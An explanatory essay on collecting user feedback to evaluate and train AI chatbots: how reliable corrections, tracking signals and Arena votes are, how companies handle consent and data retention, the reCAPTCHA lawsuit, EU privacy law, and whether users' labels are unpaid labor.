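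The percentages for real conversations are less reliable than those for planted errors. An AI judge also decided whether each issue was fixed, and its agreement with human annotation had a kappa of 0.81 on planted errors but 0.24, only a little better than chance, on 63 real cases. The judge also counted a revision as a repair if it did what the complaint asked, even when the user had complained about something that was correct. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call the measure an approximation for this reason. The jump from 70% to 89% probably reflects a real benefit, since the planted errors showed the same pattern, but its size is uncertain.

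Experiments by Liu and colleagues partly support the criticism of AI graders. In one comparison, a reward model given only the original request scored the answer informed by the complaint higher 19% of the time. When the model was also given the complaint, the figure rose to 48%. Missing information about what the user wanted is therefore part of the problem, but not all of it, because 48% is still no better than chance.

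The two results are compatible, because a complaint can help a model fix its current answer without making it better at answering other people's questions. Developers can already use corrections to find failures or to build a test from them. It is still unclear whether corrections are useful for training.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also measured how much less specific feedback helps. Telling the model that its answer was wrong raised the repair rate by about 3 percentage points for the large model and 10 for the small one. Saying what the problem was raised it by about 6 and 17 points, and giving the full fix raised it by 9 and 32. A thumbs-down is roughly equivalent to "wrong", so a developer that keeps only ratings discards most of the help a correction could give.

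### Mouse and eye movements

The signal that requires the least effort from users is one they produce just by reading. Chang and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to question AI models about topics they had heard of but did not know well. Software recorded each worker's mouse activity and, with consent, used their webcam to estimate where they were looking on the screen. After filtering out poor data, the team had 1,336 multi-turn question-and-answer sessions from 59 workers. In 695 of those sessions, the worker compared two answers side by side and chose one.

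The researchers trained reward models to predict those choices. A model that read only the text was right about 55% of the time, hardly better than guessing. The answers came from strong models and rarely contained mistakes that a newcomer to the topic would notice. A model that used features of the mouse and eye movements and the lengths of the question and answers reached 64%. Workers tended to spend longer on the answer they preferred and to get further through it.

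The 64% accuracy may be slightly too high because the team chose the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the sessions it then tested the model on. With every feature included, accuracy was 61%.

Mouse movements helped the model more than eye movements did. It was right 63% of the time without the eye data and 61% without the mouse data. People have to scroll through a long answer, so the mouse roughly follows where they are reading. On short answers, mouse and eye movements are only weakly related, and the webcam's eye data helps more. Products could record mouse movements without new equipment, which is why Chang and colleagues warn that their work might encourage companies to track users without consent.

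The team also used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models. An AI judge scored the models' answers from 1 to 10. Training raised scores by an average of 0.12 points when the predictions used text alone and 0.35 points when they also used mouse data. Some caution is in order, given how AI judges did with corrected answers.

Even a perfect version of this reward model would predict only which answer the worker preferred. The workers were also unusual users because they were paid, had to ask at least three questions and stay for at least 90 seconds, and knew that the software was tracking them. Someone at work who keeps a paragraph on screen for a long time might like it, be struggling to understand it, or have left to answer the phone.

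### How Arena collects votes

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, asks users directly for their preferences. It gives people free access to many AI models. In its battle mode, a visitor types a request and receives answers from two unnamed models. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting that one answer is better, that the two tie, or that both are bad. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the names are hidden count towards the public rankings.

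Arena converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from the results of paired contests. On the usual scale, the chance that model A beats model B in a vote with a winner is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their scores. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. The method takes account of the opponent, so a model gains more from beating a strong rival than a weak one.

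By late June 2026, Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes. That is about one vote for every nine conversations, although Arena also has a chat mode with no voting. It had built a business on this activity with an annualized run rate of $100 million. Voters are unpaid, and in 2025 LMArena told them there was no pressure to vote if they were unsure which answer was better.

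Much less is public about who Arena's users are. Arena describes them as a mixture of enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, but doesn't give proportions. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that their requests between April and July 2025 came in more than 100 languages, with slightly over half in English, and that 26% involved coding. Liu and colleagues note that people visit Arena to evaluate models, and that their chats are shorter than those in WildChat and contain more odd cases and poorly defined tasks. Arena's rankings may therefore not match the preferences of people who use a chatbot for everyday tasks.

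### Style and rising standards

Voters also respond to how an answer looks. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) examined about 137,000 French-language votes from Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. An answer's odds of winning were 19% higher for each standard deviation of extra bold text, controlling for the competing models and other formatting. The figure fell to 11% after also controlling for length, vocabulary and sentence structure. Longer answers and those with a more varied vocabulary also won more often.

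Adjusting for all these features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the original and adjusted rankings with outside tests and found no evidence that the adjusted one measured ability better. A long answer may win because it is more complete, and bold text can make instructions easier to follow. The researchers recommend publishing both rankings. *compar:IA* (2026), which introduced the French site, adds that voters may favor confident or faster answers, and that some may not read both answers before choosing.

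"Both are bad" votes have a different problem. They can become more common because people have come to expect more from AI, even when the models have not changed. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of unchanged models. Voters did not know which models they were judging, and the share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Individual voters also chose it more often over time, so a change in who was voting cannot explain all of the rise. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes with a winner stayed flat, so people had not changed their minds about which model was better.

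A developer that relied on thumbs-down ratings could easily mistake this sort of change for a decline in its product. Chen and colleagues suggest keeping some unchanged models in use as a reference. When they used other unchanged models to estimate each month's drift and removed it, the average upward trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

### Selective testing by developers

Votes also become less reliable when developers can choose which results the public sees. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Arena let companies test several versions of a model privately and release only the one they liked best. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. Even if all 27 had been equally good, their scores would have differed by chance, and publishing the highest would have made the model look better than it was.

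LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed the size of the effect. It calculated an advantage of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. By the formula above, 11 points raises a model's chance of winning an even contest from 50% to 51.6%. LMArena also denied favoring large companies, saying that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had capacity for. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of Singh's co-authors work at Cohere, which enters its own models on it.

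Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test multiple private versions, but marks a score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in after release. These votes correct for luck but not for a developer choosing the version with the most appealing style, because the new voters are likely to find that style appealing too.

Companies also learn from the votes themselves. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test, Arena-Hard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that this test uses a fixed set of 500 questions and an AI judge, so the gain is weak evidence of how the model would do in real votes.

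Votes on Arena are preference labels however that argument is settled. Arena now lists a separate Alignment Index among its leaderboards, according to its *How It Works*.

### A procedure for choosing a signal

A developer should name the behavior it wants to oversee before looking at what its software logs. For a chatbot that summarizes apartment leases for tenants, that behavior might be "leaves out a charge that the tenant will have to pay," which is specific enough for two people reading the lease to agree on whether a summary does it. "Bad summaries" is too vague, because one tenant may object to the tone and another to the length.

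The developer should next ask whether and when the user can see that behavior. A tenant reading only the summary cannot see that a cleaning fee is missing. A thumbs-up might reflect whether the summary was clear, but it provides almost no information about omissions. A vote between two summaries has the same limitation, unless one of them mentions the fee. The tenant can notice the problem after opening the lease or receiving a bill, so the developer should look for later messages that name a missing charge. The developer could also show the relevant clauses beside the summary, which would make an earlier reaction more informative.

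The best signal depends on the behavior. A programmer can see from an approval prompt that an agent is about to delete a folder, so a refusal is a useful signal. If the concern is whether an email sounds like its sender, the sender's edits are among the best signals.

The developer also has to consider which users will give no sign of a problem. Tenants who trust the summary will not open the lease, and some who find the mistake will stop using the product. Even dissatisfied users who keep talking may not show it. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could detect users' self-reported dissatisfaction using only what those users wrote in the conversation. The models scored at most 15 percentage points above the 17.8% expected from random guessing.

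Treating silence as approval can therefore produce badly wrong labels. Suppose 1,000 summaries in a month leave out a charge, 200 of the tenants who receive them check the lease, and 60 write back to complain. The other 940 bad summaries would be labeled as successes. If tenants come to trust the chatbot more and only 100 check the following month, complaints might fall to 30 even though the summaries are no better. To find out whether the product has improved, the developer needs someone to check the summaries against the leases for a random sample of the tenants who said nothing.

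## Getting users' consent

To check lease summaries for a random sample of tenants, a reviewer has to read those tenants' leases, and perhaps what they told the chatbot about their debts or their landlord. The tenants agreed to use the chatbot, and may want the company to store the conversation so that they can return to it before signing, but they may not want the company to evaluate or train a model with it, or to let a contractor read it. AI products often ask users to agree to use, storage and training in a single click, although these are separate decisions.

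### What one click sends

When a user of a personal Claude account presses thumbs up or thumbs down, Anthropic stores the entire related conversation, not only the rated answer, for up to five years, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*. The company may use it for research, to study user behavior and to train models. Before using it, the company removes the link to the user's ID, and it does not combine the feedback with the person's other conversations. The stored data excludes files in connected services such as Google Drive unless the user copied them into the chat.

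Rating an answer or submitting feedback can also override a user's earlier refusal. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* warns users who have opted out of training that if they rate an answer, the entire conversation may still be used for training. Google's Keep Activity setting lets the company save users' chats and train on them. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, if users who have turned this setting off submit feedback, Google also collects their last 24 hours of chats, including uploads and data from connected apps. A complaint about a recipe could therefore also give Google a question about a blood test from the same morning. Specially trained teams review this material, and Google keeps it for up to three years.

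Developers need some context to make sense of a rating, but a reviewer can often judge an answer from the request and a few nearby messages.

### Defaults, opt-outs and retention

Most major chatbots train on consumers' conversations by default, as Barrett reported in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (2026). To opt out, users on ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans have to turn off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" (OpenAI, *Data controls in ChatGPT*). Microsoft offers a similar switch for personal Copilot accounts. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* lists the retention periods for Claude.

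| Company and product | Training on personal accounts | How long the company keeps chats | What opting out covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude | If the user allows it | Up to 30 days after the user deletes them; up to 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows training | Future training on old and new chats |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | By default | Saved chats stay in the history until the user deletes them; temporary chats, up to 30 days | New conversations |
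| Google, Gemini | While Keep Activity is on | 18 months by default; 72 hours with Keep Activity off; up to 3 years after human review | Future chats |
| Microsoft, Copilot | Unless the user opts out | 18 months | Future conversations |

The switches cover less than their names suggest. OpenAI's "Improve the model for everyone" switch does not control training on a user's wider coding environment in Codex, its coding agent, which has a separate setting for that. OpenAI may also use content from Daybreak, a program for sensitive security work, to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse, whatever the user has chosen. Anthropic makes a comparable exception for conversations flagged for safety review. Microsoft can still use conversations for advertising and other product improvements after a user opts out.

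PolitiFact reported in November 2025 that people who use Meta's chatbot cannot opt out of having their data used. Facebook's December 2025 privacy policy includes feedback to the AI among the data it collects, according to *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025).

Terms also change after people have started using a product. Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (December 2024) reported that Anthropic did not train on customers' chats by default, though ratings were one exception. The next year, the company asked users for permission to train on their chats. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave them until October 8, 2025 to decide, after which they had to choose a training setting to continue using Claude. If they agreed, the company extended retention of their chats from 30 days to five years. It also shortened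 retention for ratings, which Anthropic's *Data input controls and audit* had earlier put at ten years.

Business customers get better terms. OpenAI and Anthropic do not train on business content by default. GitHub began training on interactions with its Copilot coding assistant on April 24, 2026 unless users opt out, but it excludes its Business and Enterprise plans.

The rating button is again an exception. According to the commercial version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when an employee gives a thumbs-down, Anthropic stores the whole work conversation for up to five years and may train on it. The owner of a Team or Enterprise plan can turn ratings off. OpenAI lets organizations that use its API decide whether their members can share feedback. Employers have good reason to want this control, because a conversation may include a client's contract, which the employee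 has no right to share.

### What opting out cannot undo

A user who turns off training on Claude stops Anthropic from using their old and new chats in future training. Anthropic warns that the data stays in training runs already in progress and in models it has already trained. On Gemini, deleting a chat does not delete any copy that a human reviewer has read.

Deleting a rating does not remove what a model has learned from it. If a developer has trained a reward model on a user's thumbs-down and then used that reward model to train a chatbot, deleting the rating changes neither model. Withdrawing a rating is most useful before training starts, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI tells users in these help pages when that is.

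Protecting privacy can also make withdrawal harder. Anthropic separates feedback from the user's ID, and Google disconnects reviewed chats from the user's account. This protects users if the data leaks, but the company may then be unable to find a user's contribution when they want to withdraw it.

### The reCAPTCHA lawsuit

An American court has considered whether a company must tell users that it profits from their by-product labels. Gabriela Rojas-Lozano, who lived in Massachusetts, encountered a two-word reCAPTCHA when she opened a Gmail account in August 2014. She sued the next year on behalf of a proposed class of users, arguing that Google had extracted free labor by hiding that it used the second word for transcription. The case moved to California under Google's terms of service, and Magistrate Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley dismissed it in *Rojas-Lozano v. Google, Inc.* (2016).

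Corley found that Rojas-Lozano had not described the message she saw or claimed that she would have acted differently had she known the truth. Under California consumer law, a company is at fault for withholding a fact only if the fact is "material", meaning that a reasonable consumer would consider it important in deciding what to do. Corley saw nothing to suggest that the purpose of one word would matter to someone spending a few seconds to get free email. *Google Can Derive Undisclosed Economic Benefits From CAPTCHAs* (2016), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, recounts that Corley asked at the hearing whether Rojas-Lozano would have refused to type the second word, and that Rojas-Lozano's lawyer could not say. Corley did not let her revise the complaint.

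Corley also rejected the claim of financial harm, writing that "Google's profit is not Plaintiff's damage." Rojas-Lozano had pointed to *Fraley v. Facebook*, in which users could sue because Facebook had used their names and photographs in advertisements. Corley noted that a California statute gives people a right in the commercial use of their identity, but Rojas-Lozano had cited no statute that assigned value to the seconds it takes to type a word. On fairness, she weighed those seconds against a free Gmail account and the improvement of Google Books and Google Maps, and found no harm that outweighed the benefits.

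Much of this reasoning depends on how little the user gave. Typing a smudged word from an old newspaper reveals nothing about the user, but a rated conversation may describe their illness or divorce. Some people would probably not press thumbs-down if they knew that it would also send a day's chats, so a modern plaintiff might well show that the omission was material. Showing damage would still be difficult. Corley relied on an earlier ruling that Google's earnings from users' personal information did not prove that the users had lost anything.

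### European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, requires a company to have a legal basis for each use of personal data. One basis is consent, which people must give freely and can withdraw at any time, although withdrawal does not make earlier use unlawful. Another is "legitimate interest", which lets a company use data without permission if the company's need outweighs the effect on the person. The person can object, but the company may continue if it shows compelling grounds.

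Google's notice for European users lists different legal bases for processing different parts of the same conversation. Google relies on its contract with the user to answer requests, and on legitimate interest to improve its models with typed chats and feedback. It asks for consent before using audio recordings for that purpose. A user can therefore withdraw consent for the recording of a spoken complaint, but can only object to the use of a typed one.

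The GDPR also ties data to the purpose for which a company collected it, so a developer that gathered ratings to correct its chatbot cannot freely reuse them for an incompatible purpose. In practice, a broadly stated purpose weakens this protection. Google's stated purpose for feedback is to provide, improve and develop its products, services and machine-learning technologies, which covers almost everything an AI company might want to do.

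EU lawmakers are negotiating whether developers may train on personal data without consent. The European Commission proposed letting companies rely on legitimate interest to train and operate AI systems, as the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* summarizes. A compromise text from May 2026 removed that provision, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The member states restored it in their agreed position on October 21, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus* ("data omnibus"), notes that developers often rely on legitimate interest already and the new article would write this practice into law. The Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and the text can still change.

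noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the Council's plan "digital expropriation". Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus* points out that under the Commission's version, companies would still have to be transparent, show that they need the data and collect no more than necessary. A developer might then have to explain why it needs a whole day of chats to handle a complaint about one answer.

Another part of the package affects feedback after a company removes the user's name. The Commission wanted such data to stop counting as personal for any organization that cannot re-identify the user. The GDPR might then not have applied to a contractor who reviews chats with the names removed. The Council would keep the existing definition of personal data, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

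### Why research ethics boards rarely see these systems

Researchers who study people usually need approval from an ethics board, called an institutional review board in the United States. Vepřek and colleagues explain that human computation mostly falls outside this requirement because the boards protect "human subjects", and a person who labels a picture of a galaxy is helping to study the galaxy rather than being studied. It is often unclear whether such projects need review. When a board does review one, it applies standards from biomedical research, and the group found those standards' definitions of risk and benefit hard to apply to its own online projects.

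Users of an AI product can go from judging its output to being research subjects without noticing. A tenant who marks a summary as wrong is helping to evaluate it. If the company then examines whether tenants in debt complain less often, it is studying the tenants. Anthropic's feedback terms allow the same click to be used for both purposes.

Vepřek and colleagues propose first deciding whether a project needs traditional review, based on its goals and what participants have to do. An ethics expert would then work with the researchers instead of only judging the project at the end. The expert could try a working copy of the project as a participant would and suggest changes on the screen. A public repository would store earlier decisions, so a new project similar to an approved one would need review only where it differs. Unclear cases would go to a panel that includes volunteers from the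 human computation community, and the panel's answers could lead to changes in the guidelines.

The group was building this into Civium, a citizen science platform whose volunteers know they are contributing to research. It would only partly work for a commercial chatbot. Reviewers could easily try a rating button and see that it sends 24 hours of chats. But a company would have to give them access, and volunteers who enjoy classifying scientific images may not share the concerns of someone asking a chatbot about an eviction notice.

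### Is it enough to tell people?

The argument for relying on disclosure is that each user contributes little, users share the benefit, and adults can decide for themselves. Companies publish their terms, and some also notify users when they give feedback. OpenAI's feedback form warns that the company may train on the current chat, and Anthropic showed a similar message in 2024. If someone reads that warning and still submits feedback, a separate permission form adds little except annoyance.

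This argument is persuasive for a rating with a clear notice beside it, but weaker for implicit feedback, where users have no obvious moment to read a notice. GitHub's program covers suggestions that programmers accept or modify, and they accept suggestions to get on with their work. They may have read about the training in a blog post or on a settings page months earlier, or they may have missed it.

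Critics of these schemes can also argue that disclosure means little when the only way to refuse is to leave. Rojas-Lozano could type both words or do without Gmail. A well-informed user of Meta's chatbot has much the same choice. Switching to a competitor solves only part of the problem at best if most competitors have the same default, and people may not be able to choose the software their school or landlord uses.

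OpenAI trains on users' conversations by default even when they pay for Plus or Pro, so defenders' argument that a free service has to be paid for somehow doesn't cover those subscribers. AI companies also serve businesses without training on their data by default, so they evidently don't need to train on a customer's conversations to be able to answer that customer.

A product can let users refuse consent without penalty. GitHub says that people who opt out keep full use of its AI features. Anthropic set a 2025 deadline for users to choose, but those who chose "no" could keep using its product. The objection about lost access therefore applies strongly to some products and only weakly to others. Even the better products still tie rating an answer to sharing the conversation, so a user can't use the rating button to report a dangerous answer about their medication without handing over the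 conversation too.

### How consent changes the data

When some users don't share their data, the labels represent only those who do. heise's *Only with opt-out* (2026) reports that GitHub's training data excludes business customers, students and teachers with free Pro accounts, and everyone who opts out. A fault that appears mainly in large companies' old payroll systems would seldom show up in that data.

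Differences in who consents can mislead a developer. Suppose 10,000 people each have one conversation with a chatbot, and those with health questions are less willing to share their conversations.

| | Everyday questions | Health questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Conversations with a serious mistake | 160 | 200 | 360 |
| Conversations whose users consent | 6,400 | 600 | 7,000 |
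| Serious mistakes among those | 128 | 60 | 188 |

The true rate of serious mistakes is 3.6%, but the developer sees 188 in 7,000, or 2.7%. Health questions account for more than half of all mistakes but less than a third of those the developer sees, so the developer is also likely to work on the wrong problem.

In general, let *p* be the share of conversations whose users consent, *C* the mistake rate among them and *R* the rate among the rest. The developer measures *C*, while the true rate is *pC* + (1 − *p*)*R*. The error is the difference between them:

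*C* − [*pC* + (1 − *p*)*R*] = (1 − *p*)(*C* − *R*)

In the example, the error is 0.3 × (2.7% − 5.7%), or about −0.9 percentage points. Collecting more conversations in the same way does not reduce it, because the formula does not depend on how many there are. The error shrinks only if fewer people refuse or those who refuse are more like those who agree.

A developer that knows how many of its users ask about health can correct for part of this by giving more weight to each health conversation whose user consented. In the example, the correction works perfectly because users who ask about health encounter mistakes at the same rate whether or not they are willing to share. It would fail if people with the most serious illnesses were the least willing to share, since weighting can't recover cases that are missing altogether.

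This gives developers a real argument for collecting data by default. Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* defends training on consumer conversations on the grounds that they offer greater breadth and diversity, and Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) argues that its models need Europeans' data to reflect their languages and cultures. An opt-out scheme probably produces more representative labels than one that waits for volunteers, but some of those labels come from people who never made a decision. A developer can instead reduce the error from relying on volunteers by making the request easier to accept, for example by letting people share one answer rather than a whole conversation.

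### What a defensible request would tell the user

At signup, the company should explain what it stores in order to run the service and for how long, and ask about training separately, with neither answer selected in advance. Few people will remember the details when they first rate an answer weeks later, so the rating button needs its own short notice. For the lease chatbot, it could offer two choices:

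- "Send only my rating."
- "Send my rating, this answer and the part of the lease it summarizes. Our reviewers may read them. We will keep them for one year and may use them to train our models. You can withdraw them until training starts on June 1."

The tenant can see what is shared from the conversation, who may read it and the deadline for changing their mind. Someone who has opted out of training should see the same choices with a reminder of that setting, because a thumbs-down is weak evidence that they have reconsidered. A page listing past contributions would let the tenant withdraw them. For this to work, the company would have to keep each record linked to the person until the deadline, and it should then remove the link.

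For signals that don't come from a feedback button, such as accepted code, the software has to ask for consent before it starts recording and show an indicator for as long as it records. Approval prompts for AI agents need the most care, because a programmer who presses "No" to stop an agent from deleting a folder is trying to save the folder, not provide a label. The software should carry out the refusal at once, whatever the programmer has decided about training, and ask later whether it can use the refusal as a label.

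## Whether the contribution is labor and who should be paid

A programmer's permission to train on a refusal does not settle whether the developer owes the programmer anything in return. Companies pay contractors to make similar judgments, so several scholars argue that users who make them are unpaid workers.

### Why some scholars call it labor

Riley and Mason-Wilkes (2023), in *Dark citizen science*, compared reCAPTCHA with Galaxy Zoo, a website where volunteers sort pictures of galaxies by shape. Galaxy Zoo is citizen science, research in which members of the public help gather or analyze data. The work is much the same in both, since people look at a picture and report what they see. Riley and Mason-Wilkes found that the two differ in who knows about the work, who controls it and who benefits. The last column of the table extends their five points of comparison to a coding assistant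 whose developer trains it on the suggestions programmers accept.

| | Galaxy Zoo | reCAPTCHA | Coding assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | New knowledge about galaxies | Transcribed text and labeled pictures | A better assistant |
| Process | Volunteers classify pictures | Visitors type words or pick pictures | Programmers accept or reject code |
| Perceptibility | Everyone knows the purpose | Few people know it | Depends on the notice |
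| Power | Volunteers choose a project and can stop at any time | Visitors must finish to get in | Depends on whether they can opt out |
| Public effect | Assumed to be good | Open to debate | Mostly private, through the product |

Even people who look for the purpose of reCAPTCHA have trouble finding it. Google said on its website that the labeled pictures can help train machine-learning systems, but didn't say which ones. Many people assumed that the pictures were used to train Google's self-driving cars, until Google denied it and Vox had to retract the claim.

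Riley and Mason-Wilkes object that Google keeps the profits, but the remedy they describe includes no wage. Visitors would see a note explaining what their answers are for, and could opt out and still take the security test. Riley and Mason-Wilkes think these changes would be enough to turn reCAPTCHA into ordinary citizen science.

*Human-aided artificial intelligence* (Mühlhoff, 2019) focuses more on how software gets people to do the work. Games make it fun, and social networks make it part of friendship, as when people tag each other in photographs. Insurers offer discounts to customers who wear an activity tracker, and platforms such as Mechanical Turk pay a few cents a task. Mühlhoff calls reCAPTCHA's method "trapping and tracking", because users must complete the task to get to something else they want. Google Search uses the same method when it records which results people click on.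 The method works because most users don't know that they are contributing and feel unable to do without the service.

In the University of Auckland's *AI is exploiting our unwitting, unwaged labour* (2023), Morreale claims more broadly that nearly everyone who uses a phone or a computer is an exploited AI trainer. Morreale and colleagues use the term "unwitting labourers" for people who accept an autocorrect suggestion, add a song to a playlist or mark an email as spam, because these people do not know about the work, have not consented to it and receive no wage, and a company uses what they did for another purpose. The researchers use a Marxian definition of exploitation, in which a company exploits people by keeping the surplus value they produce, whether or not those people agreed.

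Most paid jobs are also exploitation by that definition, so it doesn't help determine what a developer owes users in particular. The change of purpose is more informative. People who mark an email as spam usually want the filter to learn from it, but someone who tells a chatbot that its soup recipe serves two people instead of four wants the recipe corrected, and may have no interest in the company's next model.

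### Whether the effort was being spent anyway

Defenders of by-product labels reply that producing them takes users no extra work. Mühlhoff recounts a 2006 talk in which von Ahn pointed to the nine billion hours people spent playing solitaire in 2003 and called such time "wasted human cycles". The original reCAPTCHA mostly supports this defense, since it took most visitors no longer than the puzzle it replaced.

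The picture puzzles that Google introduced in 2014 are harder to defend on this ground. By 2010, researchers had built a program that solved the common picture puzzles of the time with 100% accuracy. Some critics infer that Google wanted the labels more than the security, but this is a guess about motive, and a weak test can still slow attackers down. In 2016, a program for solving Google's puzzles took about 19 seconds on each and failed on nearly 30% of them.

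A developer can ask whether the software would still ask users the question if the company kept none of the answers. A coding tool would still ask for approval, because the programmer needs to be able to stop the command. A chatbot would have no reason to write a second answer and ask the user to choose between the two, unless people find the choice useful in itself. Some cases are mixed. In 2017, Facebook began telling users when it recognized their face in a photograph and asking whether it was them. The company presented the feature as a privacy control, but Mühlhoff points out that the replies also steadily supplied corrections for its face recognition.

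Added questions take little time from each person but a lot in total. Suppose a chatbot with 100 million users shows each of them a second answer once a week, and each user takes 20 seconds to read it and choose the better one. Each user gives up about 17 minutes a year. Together they spend about 556,000 hours a week, as much as almost 14,000 full-time employees work. Losing so little time is a good reason to think that no user suffers much harm, but it doesn't follow that the developer should keep everything those employees would have earned.

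Defenders also point out that users get a service in return, and that the result may benefit everyone. According to TechRadar's *Captcha if you can*, reCAPTCHA had finished digitizing the Google Books archive and 13 million *New York Times* articles by 2011. Von Ahn thought it mattered who gained. Riley and Mason-Wilkes quote him saying in 2009 that reCAPTCHA did not digitize checks because banks already made enough money. An AI company that uses the labels to improve a product it sells would have difficulty meeting that standard.

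### Where the figure of 819 million hours comes from

Critics often support the labor argument with a large estimate of unpaid hours. An essay published by Cordite states that people have put 819 million hours of unpaid labor into reCAPTCHA, worth about $6.1 billion in wages. TechRadar's *A tracking cookie farm for profit* traces the hours to a study of how people at a university used the second version of reCAPTCHA, which has the tick box and the picture puzzles. The study's data cover about 9,000 puzzles. To estimate the total for the whole internet, the researchers took a figure of 100 million puzzles a day from a reCAPTCHA help page archived in 2010 and applied it to every day of fourteen years.

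Text puzzles: 100 million × 365 × 5 years ≈ 183 billion, at 9.8 seconds each ≈ 497 million hours

Later version: 100 million × 365 × 9 years ≈ 329 billion, at 3.53 seconds each ≈ 322 million hours

They then multiplied the total hours by $7.50, which they gave as the US federal minimum wage. The minimum is $7.25, which lowers the result to $5.9 billion. This error is small compared with the uncertainty in the other numbers. The 3.53-second figure came mostly from students, and an earlier study of paid online workers recorded times about twice as long. Visitors also lived all over the world, many in countries where wages are far below the US minimum. The next table keeps the 511 billion puzzles and changes only the average time and the wage.

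| Average time per puzzle | Total hours | Value at $2 an hour | At $7.50 | At $15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 142 million | $0.3 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.1 billion |
| 5.8 seconds (the study's average) | 819 million | $1.6 billion | $6.1 billion | $12.3 billion |
| 13 seconds | 1.8 billion | $3.7 billion | $13.8 billion | $27.7 billion |

The highest value is almost a hundred times the lowest, even without changing the number of puzzles. The researchers considered their figures lower bounds, and reCAPTCHA may well have grown after 2010. They also warned that a trained economist would find the analysis amateurish.

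A bigger problem is that the hours include all the time people spent on the test, even though websites would have needed some test anyway. About half the time on the later version was spent ticking the box, which doesn't label any pictures. In the text version, only one of the two words needed transcribing. So 819 million hours, a rough guess at how long people spent proving they were human, is a poor estimate of how long they spent labeling.

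The same study valued the labels at between $8.75 billion and $32.3 billion each time Google sold the full set. This assumes that each of 250 billion puzzles produced a label worth the price of Google's commercial labeling service. But in its first year reCAPTCHA needed about 2.7 puzzles to decipher one word, and nobody has shown that Google sold the set even once. TechRadar also repeated an estimate of $888 billion for tracking cookies, the small files that let advertisers recognize a visitor. The researchers reached that figure by counting a new $2.70 cookie for every one of 329 billion sessions, or about 40 for every person alive.

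### Arena, Yupp and hCaptcha

Arena, the site where visitors vote between two unnamed models, is a better test of the labor argument because its revenue is public. In September 2025 it began selling AI developers and other companies detailed analyses based on its users' judgments. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that annualized revenue rose from $30 million in December to $100 million in June 2026. Annualized revenue extends a recent rate over a full year, and Arena's customers pay by usage, so next year's total could be quite different. Investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

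In *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, Asplund contrasts Arena with Scale AI and Mercor, which pay contractors and PhDs to grade AI output. Arena's users grade it for free, partly to try unreleased models. They know they are comparing models, and they can leave or use the site without voting. Arena is therefore much closer to Galaxy Zoo than to reCAPTCHA on perceptibility and power. Its business could not exist without these volunteers, but they have no share in it.

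Yupp also offered free access to many models and sold evaluations to AI laboratories, but it paid users for their feedback in credits they could exchange for money. IT之家's *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (2026) reports that Yupp attracted more than 1.3 million users and some paying laboratories. It closed on March 31, 2026, saying it had never found a strong enough fit between its product and the market.

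At least two companies that don't pay voters have succeeded and one that did has failed, but these are too few cases to tell whether payment made the difference. Arena also had a head start of more than a year and a leaderboard that laboratories already quoted in their announcements. Sacra's *Design Arena* estimates that another site with free public voting reached $60 million in annualized revenue in July 2026, although The Next Web wrote that Arena had no direct competitor left.

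hCaptcha, a rival of reCAPTCHA, introduced payment at a different point. Companies that needed labeled pictures paid hCaptcha, and it passed some of the money to the websites that showed the puzzles. The visitors who solved the puzzles got nothing except access to the page. A website can switch to another security test if the terms are poor, so hCaptcha had a reason to pay it. Visitors have no such choice, and their effort alone gave hCaptcha no reason to pay them.

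### Why payment per label comes to so little

If Arena had divided a year's revenue of $100 million equally among the 10 million monthly users it reports, each would have received $10, and Arena would have had nothing left to run the site. With Asplund's lower count of five million users, each would have received $20.

A user of an ordinary chatbot would get less. In 2023, Google's labeling service charged customers between $35 and $129 for 1,000 labels, or roughly 3.5 to 13 cents for each one. Consider someone who rates two answers a week, which is already more than most people do:

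104 ratings a year × 3.5 to 12.9 cents ≈ $3.60 to $13.40 a year

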